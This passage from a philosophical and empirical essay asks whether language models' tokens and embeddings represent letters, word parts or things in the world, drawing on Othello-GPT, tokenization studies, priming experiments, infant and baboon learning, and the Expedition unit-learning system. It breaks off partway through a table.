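On informational theories, a state can represent something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein point to a causal chain in which cats lead people to write about cats, and that text shapes the model's internal states. Williams considers it a serious obstacle that people so often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary. The word "dog" in a novel is poor evidence that a dog is nearby, but it is better evidence of what dogs are like, because fictional dogs usually bark as real ones do. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a unit indicates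 the presence of a dog more than the claim that it carries information about dogs as a kind.

For a unit to be about something, it must carry information about that thing, and the system must use that information. The clearest case of both comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as F5 D6 C3. Although they never described the rules or the board to it, they could use probes to read from its hidden states whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited the hidden states to flip a square, the model changed its next move to suit the altered board. So a model can represent something that its input never displays. But as Goldstein and Levinstein concede, the rules of Othello work like a grammar for lists of moves, so the board is much closer to the text than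 a dog is.

### Structure

On structural theories, a set of representations is about some domain when relations among the representations mirror relations in the domain, as on a map. Red is more like orange than like green, so a model that mirrored the colours would satisfy

$$d(v_{red}, v_{orange}) < d(v_{red}, v_{green})$$

where $v$ is the hidden state for a colour word and $d$ is the distance between two of them. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a modest match of this kind between three text-only models, including Google's BERT, and a standard map of perceived colour.

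Mirroring is easy to achieve, however, because you can match almost any structure with almost any other if you can choose the relations freely. The mathematician Max Newman raised this objection in 1928. Søgaard answers that nobody chooses the relations freely here, because the measure of distance inside the model is fixed.

Williams raises a subtler problem, which is that a model could mirror colours without representing them. If people use "red" and "orange" in similar sentences because the colours are similar, a model that tracked only the statistics of colour words would mirror the colours as a side effect. To represent the colours, it would have to exploit its match with them, so that its success depended on how good that match was.

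Researchers could test whether a unit is about the world or about text by using cases where the two differ. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's hidden states to fit either the true capitals or the more common pairings, and see which adjustment helps the model more. In 2023, Yida Chen and colleagues ran a test similar to half of this experiment on the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They pushed the hidden states for cities away from the values that fitted the cities' true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming each city's country. But they did not run a matching test with text statistics, so the result is compatible with either explanation.

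Søgaard thinks the existing evidence is enough for "weak" reference, which is reference to some other representation of the world, such as an image model's. Researchers have lined up the vector spaces of different languages well enough to extract bilingual dictionaries without translated examples. Bender and Koller anticipated this kind of result and wrote that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages ever translated as well as ordinary systems, it would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding.

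A match between English and German might still reflect only how people write. A match between a text model and an image model is stronger evidence, because it shows that the structure is not peculiar to text. It does not refute Williams's objection, though, since text statistics that happened to mirror the world would produce the same match.

### Function

Neither information nor mirroring explains how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents fly-or-bee and is right every time. Teleological theories avoid this by appealing to function. The state represents flies because natural selection favoured it for detecting them, so a response to a bee is a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein think that training, which keeps the changes that reduce prediction error, resembles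 selection closely enough to give a model's states functions too.

It is less clear which functions these are. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong about Poland, but next-token training rewards the answer because it correctly predicts what people will write. Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, therefore considers later training on human feedback important, since raters can mark an answer down for being false.

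Søgaard objects that this training might change nothing in a model that was already good enough. Two models could then be identical, yet only the one that had the extra training would refer to anything, which does sound odd. But anyone who thinks content depends on history accepts that identical systems can differ in content, so the objection will mostly persuade people who already doubt teleological theories.

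Next-token training may also be enough by itself to link a model to the world. A model could predict a physics textbook better by representing the physics, and Williams allows that a model might work out the true capital as a step toward predicting what a badly informed writer would say. If so, the premise that a text-trained model has no link to the world is false, though one must still show that particular models use the link. Cojocariu (2026), however, maintains in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that the problem is still unsolved, while agreeing with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the grounding that matters is the link to things themselves.

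### What images change

Once a model has learned from photographs as well as text, text is no longer its only link to the world. Bender and Koller themselves allow that a system could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or records of interaction. Photographs are also less likely than text to leave out a dog that was present, because a dog in front of the camera appears in the picture whether or not anyone thinks it worth mentioning. Goldstein and Levinstein add that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini process images with the same basic architecture as text, so the sceptic's argument would apply at most to models trained only on text.

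Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's units to be about things in the world. A model receives a picture of a dog as vectors, so linking these to the vectors for the word "dog" only links representations to each other. In their view, whether the vectors are about dogs depends on whether training gave them the function of carrying information about dogs.

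### Letters and token numbers

The argument has much less force for form concepts. Bender and Koller count the bytes in a file as linguistic form and accept that models learn a good deal about the structure of form. A model that reads characters receives a particular number whenever an "l" occurs. It needs no connection to the letter other than through text, because the letter is part of the text.

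Even so, the model has access to less of the letter than a human reader does. In the usual computer code for English characters, "L" is 76 and "l" is 108, and nothing about those numbers shows that they stand for the same letter. The model has to learn this from how people use the two characters. It is never shown the shape of an L unless its training includes images.

A model that reads tokens is one step further from the letters than a model that reads characters. If "lemon" is a single token, the model receives one index number, which has no parts for the letters. The letters are then a hidden cause of the input, as dogs are, and the model has to infer them from indirect evidence such as typing errors, rhymes, acronyms and alphabetical lists.

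Still, unlike the word "dog", which often occurs without a dog, the token "lemon" never occurs without its five letters. Single letters are usually in the vocabulary too, so when someone spells out "l, e, m, o, n", the model receives the letters one at a time. The grounding argument is therefore no reason to deny a token-reading model the concept LETTER L. Experiments on letter knowledge have to determine whether the model has learned enough from this evidence to have the concept.

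If models learn the letters inside tokens, that would be a second example, after Othello, of a model representing something that its input does not show directly. A sceptic could fairly reply that letters, unlike actual dogs, appear elsewhere in the text.

### The token "dog"

A language model might have a token "dog" whose embedding is a row of 768 numbers. The row might represent the string d-o-g, the animal, both or neither.

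The embedding row for "dog" represents the string, going by information alone. The model looks up that row only when the token "dog" has occurred, which guarantees that those three letters were in the text but makes the presence of a dog only somewhat more likely. However, a row of random numbers would come with the same guarantee, and so did GPT-J's nearly useless row for "SolidGoldMagikarp". The guarantee comes from the tokenizer and is no evidence that the model has learned anything about spelling.

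The model may be able to get more than one kind of information out of the 768 numbers in an embedding. One direction might separate tokens that start with "d" from other tokens, and another might separate animals from furniture. "Dog" can score high on both, so its embedding could represent both the string and the animal.

The possibility of error helps to tell these apart. The lookup cannot confuse "dog" with "cat", so the row as a whole is never wrong about which token occurred. But if the row for "dog" scored high for "starts with b" and the model misspelled the word as a result, the model would be wrong about the string, whereas if the row scored high for laying eggs and the model therefore said that dogs lay eggs, it would be wrong about dogs. Millière and Buckner suggest confirming such a diagnosis by checking whether a probe reads the wrong value from the model's internal state when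 the model gives a wrong answer, then correcting that value to see whether the answer becomes correct.

If changing the embedding of "dog" made the model misspell the word but still expect dogs to bark, that would be evidence that the embedding represents the string. It would be evidence that the embedding represents the animal if a change altered the model's answers about barking and pets but not its spelling. An equivalent change to the embeddings of "hound" and "puppy" should then have a similar effect. If researchers could find neither kind of change, the embedding might be just a label that later layers use to look up what the model has learned about dogs, in which case it would represent neither the string nor the animal.

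Context makes it harder to argue that the embedding row for "dog" is about the animal. The row is the same in "the dog barked" and "she ate a hot dog", so any information it contains about animals is a hindrance in the second sentence, and later layers have to override it.

Even clear evidence that the embedding is about the animal would leave open Williams's rival explanation, that the model tracks how people write about dogs. To rule this out, researchers would need facts about dogs that writing about dogs doesn't reflect. The four-legged dogs that Bender and Koller mention offer an example. Almost all dogs have four legs, so writers have little reason to say so, and they probably mention a dog's legs more often when one is missing. If fitting the embedding to real dogs helped the model more than fitting it to the usual wording, that would favour the view that the embedding is about the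 animal. Williams would look for better predictions in a model trained only to predict the next token, and for truer answers in one also trained on human feedback.

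## Vocabulary tokens and the word parts people use

Some tokens are whole words, such as "dog", but many are only parts of words. People use parts of words too. Someone who has never seen "unmicrowaveable" can work out what it means from "un", "microwave" and "able". Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of words morphemes. The "ing" in "walking" is a morpheme, but the "ing" in "king" is not. Byte-pair encoding chooses tokens by frequency alone, so its tokens match morphemes only where the morphemes happen to be frequent strings. If tokens always matched morphemes, a language model would start with units that people also have, and "ing" would be a fair candidate for a concept.

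### Good splits and bad ones

In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) gives the example of "annoyingly", which GPT-4's tokenizer sensibly splits into "annoying" and "ly". The tokenizer splits "misgovern" into "mis", "g" and "overn", which keeps the prefix intact but breaks up the stem. Long tokens can also hide morphemes. "Government", "governance" and "governor" are single tokens in GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and their index numbers don't connect them to "govern".

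Tokens tend to match word parts least well in rare words. *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, 2025) compares "interdisciplinary", which is a single token in GPT-4o, with "intradisciplinary", which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into "intr", "ad" and "isciplinary". The splits break up both "intra" and "disciplinary", and the middle piece looks like an unrelated English word.

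Splitting a word into tokens that aren't morphemes can still be useful, because related words may share a token. OpenAI's documentation suggests that models will often split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing". Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, point out that three generations of GPT tokenizers split "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", neither of which is a morpheme. But the first token of "encodified" is also "enc" in these tokenizers, and the two words are related. Counting how many tokens look like morphemes would miss this, so Haslett and Cai tested whether words that share a token tend to have related meanings.

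### Whether words that share a token share meaning

They took about 26,000 common words in each of 41 languages and split them with the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, whose vocabularies hold roughly 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Then they paired words that share a token. "Baton" and "bathe", for example, both begin with GPT-4's token "bat". To measure how similar two words are in meaning, they used FastText and word2vec, two older systems that give each word a single list of numbers based on the contexts in which it occurs. The similarity of two words with lists $x$ and $y$ is the cosine

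$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

which is near 1 for words that occur in similar contexts and near 0 for unrelated words.

Haslett and Cai also paired words at random, such as "baton" and "dog", to control for chance. They controlled for length too, because any two words with several letters in common are more likely than average to be related. To do this, they cut words at arbitrary points into pieces as long as real tokens. For example, GPT-4 splits "giraffes" into tokens of three, three and two letters, so they might shuffle those lengths and cut another eight-letter word, "cheetahs", into "che", "et" and "ahs". With such cuts, "baton" and "glutton" share the piece "ton".

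Pairs of words that shared a token were more similar than both kinds of control pair. In the 40 languages other than English, their cosine similarities were on average 52% higher than those of random pairs with FastText embeddings and 57% higher with word2vec. They were only 12% and 8% higher than those of pairs matched for the length of the shared string. So most of the gain over chance comes from sharing any string of that length, and choosing strings by frequency adds a modest amount. People's ratings of word similarity, available for 13 of the languages, gave results in the same direction.

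Haslett and Cai then used the program Morfessor to divide the words into morphemes. Pairs of words that shared a token were also more likely than the control pairs to share a morpheme. But when a pair shared both, the token and the morpheme were the same string only 21% of the time for GPT-2, 32% for GPT-4 and 42% for GPT-4o. A token can thus indicate a morpheme without matching it, as "enc" does.

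Even among pairs with no morpheme in common, those that shared a token were more similar than the controls. Haslett and Cai suggest that tokens reflect other links between form and meaning, such as the common origin of "purse" and "bursary". They acknowledge that the result could also arise because Morfessor makes mistakes and misses some morphemes that byte-pair encoding finds.

The results were much worse outside the Latin alphabet. GPT tokenizers merge bytes, and an Arabic letter takes two bytes and a Chinese character three, so a token in these scripts can be only part of a character. About 63% of the Arabic words in the sample begin with the same byte, so sharing it is almost no evidence that two words have similar meanings. GPT-2's tokens beat the length-matched pieces only in the 26 languages written in the Latin alphabet. GPT-4's also beat them in some languages written in Cyrillic,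 but in no other script. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary removed most of these failures. Measured with FastText, its tokens failed to beat the length-matched pieces only in Greek and Japanese. Measured with word2vec, they also failed in Chinese and Korean.

None of these measurements involves a trained language model. Haslett and Cai avoided the models' own embeddings because a word split into several tokens has no embedding of its own, and averaging its tokens' embeddings would automatically make any two words that share a token similar. Their findings therefore concern what a model could learn from its tokens. To look for signs that GPT-4 had learned this, they used its scores on a knowledge test in 26 languages other than English. More informative tokens did not predict significantly better scores overall. They seemed to help in languages with little text on the web, but some of those languages,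 such as Afrikaans, are also closely related to English.

### Whether models need morphemes

If models relied heavily on morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, then tokenizers that split words into morphemes should produce better models. Studies disagree about whether they do. Haslett notes that where morpheme-like tokens do help, most of the benefit comes from stems and little from prefixes and suffixes. Stems are often words in their own right, so this benefit is weak evidence that models have learned anything like a concept of the suffix "ing".

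The largest comparison, *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 159 small models in nine languages. Average scores varied by 4.5 percentage points among 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers, so the choice of tokenizer did matter. But no proposed measure of tokenizer quality, including measures of how well tokens respect morpheme boundaries, consistently predicted which models would do better.

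Lopardo and colleagues also tried a new measure of whether a token $w$ is a natural unit of the language:

$$U(w) = \mathrm{PMI}_{\min}(w) + \lambda \min\big(H_{\text{left}}(w),\, H_{\text{right}}(w)\big)$$

The first term measures how much more often each pair of neighbouring characters inside the token occurs together than chance would predict, and takes the lowest value. A low value suggests that the token straddles a boundary. The second term measures how hard it is to predict the characters just outside the token. Prediction is harder at the edge of a real unit. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In one family of models this measure correlated with performance in English and Turkish more strongly than any earlier measure, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted.

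A small model can apparently do about as well with unnatural tokens as with natural ones. Models could still represent morphemes, building those representations in their later layers whatever tokens they start from. If so, the match between a model's vocabulary and a dictionary of word parts would matter little.

### Tokens and human reading

People may also use word parts that linguists don't count as morphemes, so it might be better to compare tokens with readers' behaviour. In 2023, Lisa Beinborn and Yuval Pinter did this with data from lexical decision, a task in which people decide as quickly as possible whether a string of letters is a word. Haslett and colleagues report that the study found people were faster and more accurate on words with fewer tokens per letter in Dutch, English, French and Spanish. According to *ByteSpan* (2025), the correlations were reversed for invented words,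 perhaps because a fake word made of a few common chunks looks more like a real one and is harder to reject.

Tokenizers give common words few tokens, and people recognise common words quickly whatever their parts are. Tokens per letter may be little more than a rough measure of word frequency.

A Hebrew word typically interleaves a root of consonants with a pattern of vowels, so its morphemes aren't unbroken strings, but standard byte-pair encoding can only join neighbouring letters. *Splintering Nonconcatenative Languages for Better Tokenization* (2025) found that, on the same words, a version adapted to this structure tracked Hebrew readers' speed and accuracy better than standard encoding did at every vocabulary size tested. Hebrew readers seem to respond to structure that merging neighbouring letters misses.

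In *Words, Subwords, and Morphemes*, Nair and Resnik (2023) used surprisal to predict how long people spend on each word when reading English texts. Surprisal, $-\log p(\text{word} \mid \text{context})$, is high when a model gives a word a low probability. Models trained on byte-pair tokens, morphemes or whole words did not differ significantly in how well they predicted reading times. But the byte-pair tokenizer left most words in these texts whole, so the comparison hardly tested its splits. For the words it did split, surprisal jumped to much the same level whether there were two, three or four pieces. Nair and Resnik concluded that byte-pair tokens are less realistic than morphemes as a model of human reading.

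### Priming

Haslett, Chan and Hsiao reached a more favourable conclusion using priming, the effect of one word on how fast people recognise the next. Their data come from an international project with 25,163 participants in 19 languages, described in *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025). Participants decide whether a first string, the prime, is a word, and then do the same for a second, the target. French speakers took 628 milliseconds on average to recognise "morphine" after "aspirine" and 690 after the unrelated "conclusion". The difference is the priming effect. Haslett and colleagues express it in standard deviations of response time to compare languages.

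The project's organisers chose related primes for their meaning, but some also resemble the target in spelling. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "aspirine" into "aspir" and "ine", and "morphine" into "morph" and "ine". Of 16,736 related pairs in 17 languages, 11.5% shared at least one token in GPT-4o's tokenizer and 14.3% did in Llama 3's. Haslett and colleagues left out English because almost none of its related pairs shared a token.

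They asked whether a shared ending speeds people up more when it is a token. They took the pairs with at least one final letter in common and predicted the priming effect from the length of the shared ending and whether the pair shared its final token. The average effect in these pairs was about 0.14 standard deviations. The coefficient for a shared final token was 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a one-standard-deviation increase in the log length of the shared ending. The tokenizers of Llama 3 and two older multilingual models gave nearly the same figures.

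Earlier research found that shared beginnings help recognition when they are short, but that longer ones make the two words compete. Haslett and colleagues found this pattern only for beginnings that were tokens. The coefficient for the interaction between sharing a first token and the length of the overlap ranged from −0.02 to −0.06 across the four tokenizers.

They take these results as strong evidence that tokens correspond to units people use in reading. But morphemes might explain much of the effect. The "ine" in "aspirine" and "morphine" is a suffix in many drug names, and the analysis doesn't control for shared morphemes. If people recognise morphemes, and tokens match morphemes more often than arbitrary strings do, tokens will predict priming even if readers have no other units of that size. The analysis also doesn't account for word frequency. Two different words can share a final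 token only if the tokenizer splits them, and it mostly splits rarer words.

A second analysis uses the word-association task, in which people see a cue, such as "nocturnal", and give the first words that come to mind, perhaps "owl" or "night". When a cue has few words close to it in meaning, people more often give one that sounds similar, and some respond to "diurnal" with "urinal". To avoid the problem with morphemes, Haslett and colleagues used only English words that consist of a single morpheme. They took the cues that a tokenizer splits and controlled for frequency and length. Cues with fewer neighbours in meaning shared longer tokens with their associates. The coefficient was −0.018 for each of the three tokenizers they tried, compared with between −0.003 and zero for other shared strings. The effect is specific to tokens but small, since word frequency had a coefficient of about 0.05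 in the same analyses. It also appeared, more weakly, in associations produced by Llama 3, Claude 3 and Mistral.

Both analyses correlate human behaviour with a list of strings. Such a correlation could arise without readers having anything like a token, because languages reuse convenient chunks of sound and spelling, byte-pair encoding finds the frequent ones, and readers are sensitive to them for separate reasons. Researchers have to interfere with a particular unit to show that people use it. Rebecca Treiman and Jane Chafetz did this in 1987 by splitting words in two. People were faster when TWIST was split into TW and IST than when it was split into TWI and ST. A similar experiment could compare splits at token boundaries with splits elsewhere, using words whose token and morpheme boundaries differ.

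The correlation also cannot show that a language model represents its tokens as people represent word parts, because the analysis of priming would give the same result if the models built on those four tokenizers had never been trained.

### When shared tokens mislead a model

The same study did test how trained models treat words that share tokens. Haslett and colleagues measured the similarity of each word pair in the models in three ways. GPT-4o rated how related the two meanings were, and picked the odd one out from the target, the related prime and the unrelated prime. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they compared the two words' hidden states after layer 12. They correlated each measure with FastText similarity and with human priming, separately for pairs that shared a token and pairs that didn't.

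| Measure of similarity | Correlation with FastText: token shared | Not shared | Correlation with priming: token shared | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, rating | 0.054 | 0.220 | −0.045 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1, hidden states | 0.135 | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o, odd one out | 0.264 | 0.381 | 0.185 | 0.142 |

Every correlation with FastText was weaker when the words in a pair shared a token, because the models represented such pairs as similar even when their meanings differed. Two of the three correlations with human priming also fell, and the change in the third was not significant. But priming is a poor measure here, because shared spelling also speeds up people's responses.

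These pairs share letters and often a suffix as well as a token, and a model might reasonably treat a shared suffix as a sign of related meaning. Comparing hidden states also partly guarantees the result, because "ine" starts from the same embedding in both words. A better test would vary the shared token and the shared word part independently, which the Chinese writing system makes possible.

Many Chinese characters contain a component called a semantic radical, which hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎) both contain the radical for grass. Computers store each character as three bytes, assigned in an order that largely follows the radicals, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same two bytes and therefore with the same token. According to Haslett, two characters that begin with the same GPT-4 token share a radical about 70% of the time, compared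 with 2% for random pairs. The figure is 94% for GPT-4o and 92% for Llama 3.

Haslett showed GPT-4, GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 pairs of characters and asked whether they contained the same radical. The pairs shared a radical, a first token, both or neither. The table gives the effects of sharing a radical and sharing a first token on the chance that the model answered "Yes", after allowing for how similar the characters are in meaning.

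| Model | Effect of a shared first token | Effect of a shared radical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.22 | +0.57 |
| GPT-4o | +0.54 | +0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.43 | +0.19 |

All three models had some information about radicals that the shared token couldn't have provided. But GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were more likely to answer "Yes" for a pair that shared only a token than for a pair that shared only a radical. For instance, the characters for "camel" (骆) and "tailbone" (骶) begin with the same GPT-4o token, although the first contains the radical for horse and the second the radical for bone. The effect of sharing a token may be larger in these two models because of the test items, since their tokenizers split only the rarer characters.

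The shared token also affected judgements of meaning. When Haslett asked the models to rate similarity from 1 to 5, without mentioning radicals, a shared first token raised the rating by 0.26 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama 3.1. In a related experiment on suffixes in 12 European languages, including English, misleading tokens also affected how the models grouped words.

Larger vocabularies don't solve the problem, because a character that is a single token gives the model no smaller pieces to compare. When two characters shared a radical, GPT-4 gave "Yes" a probability of 0.99 if each character was split into three single-byte tokens, but only 0.22 if each was one token. The characters split into three tokens usually shared a first byte, so part of that success may come from the same shortcut that misleads the models elsewhere.

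This evidence is mixed on the five tests. The models use a shared token as a sign of something beyond the token, and they can be wrong about it, as one would expect of a representation that is about radicals. But they do poorly on unification, because they group characters by arbitrary byte order as well as by radical. Haslett's experiments don't show whether the tokens still influence the models as they process a character, or whether the models learned and stored mistaken associations during training. The experiments also used isolated characters and words, and a sentence would give a model much more information.

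### Merging tokens by meaning

Different tokens can also have the same meaning. In *Tomato, Tomahto, Tomate*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested how much worse a model performs when it can't tell such tokens apart. They worked mainly with multilingual BERT, an older Google model that learns by filling in missing words. They grouped tokens with similar embeddings and replaced each token's embedding with its group's average, calling the result a "semantic token". If "mother" and the Vietnamese "mẹ" fall into one group, the model receives the same input for both.

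Zhang and colleagues merged the tokens into groups numbering 5% of the original vocabulary, then trained the model some more. It kept 93% of its original score at finding names in text, 93% at answering questions, 88% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 89% at reranking passages by relevance to a query, but only 63% at retrieving passages from a whole collection. As a control, they kept an equally small number of ordinary tokens and dropped the rest, and performance collapsed. Three other multilingual models showed a similar trend when their tokens were merged.

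Many of the groups make sense. One has words for "they" in several languages, another has "heavy", "hard" and the Spanish "intenso", and a third has numbers from 60 to 100. These examples come from a version in which Zhang and colleagues had first used bilingual dictionaries to pull translations closer together, which partly explains the match across languages.

The groups unify varied inputs, as a meaning concept should. But the researchers imposed them and then trained the model further so it could adapt. The experiment shows that these tasks need only coarse distinctions, not whether the original model used the groups as units. "At" and "on" can share an embedding without much harm to a question-answering score, though no English speaker would say they mean the same. The method also doesn't extend easily to models that write text, because they have to output specific tokens. And most of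 the published examples are whole words, so they provide little evidence about pieces like "ing".

The token "I" can be grouped by form or by meaning. In the full-sized embeddings, it fell into a group with "A", "B", "C" and other letters. When Zhang and colleagues cut each embedding from 768 numbers to 128 and retrained the model, "I" joined the German "ich" and the Spanish "yo". The method therefore placed "I" in a group that would suit either a form concept or a meaning concept, depending on the embedding size.

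### Entries with almost nothing behind them

Grouping tokens by their embeddings assumes that the model has learned something about each token, but it has learned almost nothing about some of them. *The Impact of Token Granularity* (2024) lists these undertrained tokens among the quirks of subword tokenization, along with models' sensitivity to misspellings. For example, Land and Bartolo's test confirmed that GPT-J's token "SolidGoldMagikarp" is undertrained. An English speaker sees "solid" and "gold" in the string and may recognise Magikarp as a Pokémon, but GPT-J gets none of this from the token's index number.

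Measures based only on strings can't detect this. Comparing tokens with morphemes or reading times would give the same result for "SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-2, which could produce it, and in GPT-J, which could not. The grouping method wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it assigns every token to a group, even if the token's embedding reflects very little.

People usually learn a word part such as "ing" from the same experience that teaches them what it does, whereas a language model gets its list of units first and has to learn afterwards what each one is for.

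## Units learned from unbroken streams of letters or sounds

Unlike most language models, infants don't start with a ready-made list of units. Speakers rarely pause between words, and no acoustic cue marks word boundaries in every language, so infants have to find the words in a nearly continuous stream of sound. Researchers have given computer systems a similar problem by removing the spaces from text, or by training models on raw bytes and having them learn where to divide the sequence. Units learned in these ways may be better candidates for concepts than the entries in a tokenizer's vocabulary, because the learner forms them itself.

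### Infants and transitional probability

Sounds within a word predict each other better than sounds on either side of a word boundary. In "pretty baby", "pre" is a good predictor of "ty", but "ty" is a poor predictor of "ba", because many different words can follow "pretty". The transitional probability from a syllable $X$ to a syllable $Y$ measures this:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{frequency of } XY}{\text{frequency of } X}$$

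Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, tested whether infants can use this information. In their harder experiment, 24 infants listened for two minutes to a synthetic voice repeating four invented words in random order. Half the infants heard "pabiku", "tibudo", "golatu" and "daropi". The voice was a monotone with no pauses or stress, so the infants could find the words only from the order of the syllables.

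Suppose each word occurs 45 times and never twice in a row. The syllable "go" occurs only in "golatu", so "la" follows it all 45 times and the transitional probability is 45/45, or 1. The syllable "pi" ends "daropi", which any of the other three words can follow, so "go" comes after "pi" about 15 times and the probability is about 15/45, or 0.33. The stream therefore contains the string "pigola", but the transition from "pi" to "go" crosses a word boundary and has a lower probability. Saffran and colleagues call such a string a part-word.

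The infants then heard words and part-words repeated from a loudspeaker beside a blinking light. Each string played for as long as the infant looked at the light, up to 15 seconds. On average, the infants listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60. Infants who know something well often prefer what is new, so the longer time suggests that part-words sounded less familiar. The other half of the infants heard a different set of words, in which "pigola" was a word and "pabiku" a part-word, so the sound of particular strings cannot explain the result. In an easier experiment with another 24 infants, words were compared with strings whose syllables never occurred in that order in the stream. The difference was similar, with 7.97 seconds for words and 8.85 for the other strings.

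These results do not show which statistic the infants used. By the count above, "golatu" occurs three times as often as "pigola", so an infant who tracked only how often strings occur would also find "pigola" less familiar. A follow-up study, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, concluded that infants use transitional probabilities.

Byte-pair encoding uses only raw counts, but it would also find the words in this stream if it started from syllables. Its first eight merges would all be inside words, where each pair occurs 45 times, and would produce exactly the four words. The ninth would join two words, because the procedure has no rule for stopping at a word boundary. Transitional probability at least provides a reason to stop there, since it drops at the boundary.

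The infants may have stored "golatu" as a unit, or they may have learned only which syllables to expect next and listened longer because "go" after "pi" was surprising. Either would produce the same listening times. The infants also had to treat every "go" as the same syllable before they could learn what follows it, so learning even this simple statistic requires some existing categories.

### Baboons and printed words

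The strings in the infant experiment had no meaning, but the infants had already spent eight months listening to people talk. In *Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)*, Grainger, Dufau and colleagues (2012) gave a similar task to learners with no language. They trained six baboons to tell four-letter English words, such as DONE and VAST, from nonwords, such as DRAN and TELK. The baboons could use a touch screen whenever they liked. They touched a cross or an oval to answer "word" or "nonword", and got dry wheat for each correct answer.

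In each session of 100 trials, a baboon saw one new word on 25 trials, words it had already learned on 25, and nonwords on 50. Once it answered correctly on more than 80% of the new word's trials, that word joined the learned ones. Words were thus the strings that recurred, and a baboon could in principle have memorised them one by one. But Grainger and colleagues had also chosen words with common letter pairs and nonwords with rare ones, which gave the baboons a pattern to discover.

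Within a month and a half, the six baboons had each learned between 81 and just over 300 words, which they told apart from 7,832 nonwords with nearly 75% accuracy. Memory alone does not explain this, because all six were less likely to answer "nonword" to a word they were seeing for the first time than to a nonword. Like human readers, they also made more mistakes on nonwords that resembled the words they knew. Grainger and colleagues measured the resemblance by counting how many letters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn a nonword into each known word, and averaging the 20 lowest counts.

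Grainger and colleagues concluded that the baboons coded each string as a set of letters in a particular order. If so, the baboons would have something like form concepts of letters, without any sounds or meanings attached. Research on pigeons gives good reasons to doubt this conclusion. According to *Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, four pigeons trained on the same task learned between 26 and 58 words and did about as well as the baboons on new words. Linke, Bröker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are baboons learning "orthographic" representations?* that pigeons lack the brain pathway thought to build letter representations in primates.

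Linke and colleagues also built a much simpler learner. It represents each image with 14,476 visual features that record the contrast and direction of edges. Each feature is linked directly to the answers "word" and "nonword", and the learner adjusts these links after each trial to reduce its error. It has no units for letters, letter pairs or words, yet it learns the task almost perfectly after very little training.

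Linke and colleagues also trained the model on each animal's actual choices, including the wrong ones, to make it more like a baboon. It then matched the rises and falls in the baboons' accuracy, though that training makes the match less impressive. More tellingly, it made more mistakes on nonwords that looked like words. Like the baboons in a later test, it also tended to accept nonwords made by swapping a word's middle letters, such as "dnoe" for "done", though this effect was weak in the models of two animals.

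Linke and colleagues found that the baboons' success with new words was also modest. Over the last 10,000 trials, the best learner correctly classified 44 of 80 new words, and another baboon got half of them right. Its accuracy on new nonwords had also fallen close to chance by then, so it is very unlikely to have had a dependable rule.

*A Visual-Familiarity Account of Evidence for Orthographic Processing in Baboons (Papio papio)* also simulated each baboon's training, and attributed the results to visual familiarity. But *Deep Learning of Orthographic Representations in Baboons* trained neural networks modelled on the primate visual system on the same strings, and found that they developed representations of letters in order. So a learner can produce this behaviour with or without letter units, and we can't tell from the baboons' answers which they had. Ants that sort the dead from the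 living by a single acid raise the same problem. A fairer test for LETTER L would change the typeface or switch to lower case, which would alter the edges but not the letters.

### How Expedition builds its units

We can look directly at the units a computer program learns. Madani (2021), in *EXPEDITION*, describes the Expedition system, which he designed to discover its own units and which stores each one as an explicit string. He trained it on about 2.5 million lines of text from summaries of research projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. He removed the spaces from every line, so that "An apple (or 2) a day!" became "Anapple(or2)aday!".

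Expedition starts with one unit for each character, fewer than 100 in all. It then repeats the following steps.

1. **Segmentation.** The program reads a line and covers it with units it already has, without gaps or overlaps. Many different coverings are possible, so it tries several and keeps the best.
2. **Prediction.** Each unit has a set of weights for the units that tend to appear up to three places to its left or right. After each line, the program raises the weights for the neighbours it found and lowers the rest. The weights settle near conditional probabilities, much like the transitional probabilities in the infant study.
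3. **Joining.** From time to time, the program looks for pairs in which one unit follows another more often than its overall frequency would predict. If the pair has occurred at least ten times and passes a statistical test, the program creates a new unit by joining them.
4. **Adding a layer.** Once the units in the top layer have had enough use, Madani adds a layer on top. It contains a copy of every unit from the layer below and the newly joined pairs, so the longest possible unit doubles in length with each layer.

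Layers separate different uses of the same string. The letter "a" inside a word is surrounded by other letters, but the article "a" is surrounded by words. The program has a separate copy of "a" in each layer, so it can learn different neighbours for each use.

The table shows how a model with three layers handled part of a line, "management of these".

| Layer | Units |
|---|---|
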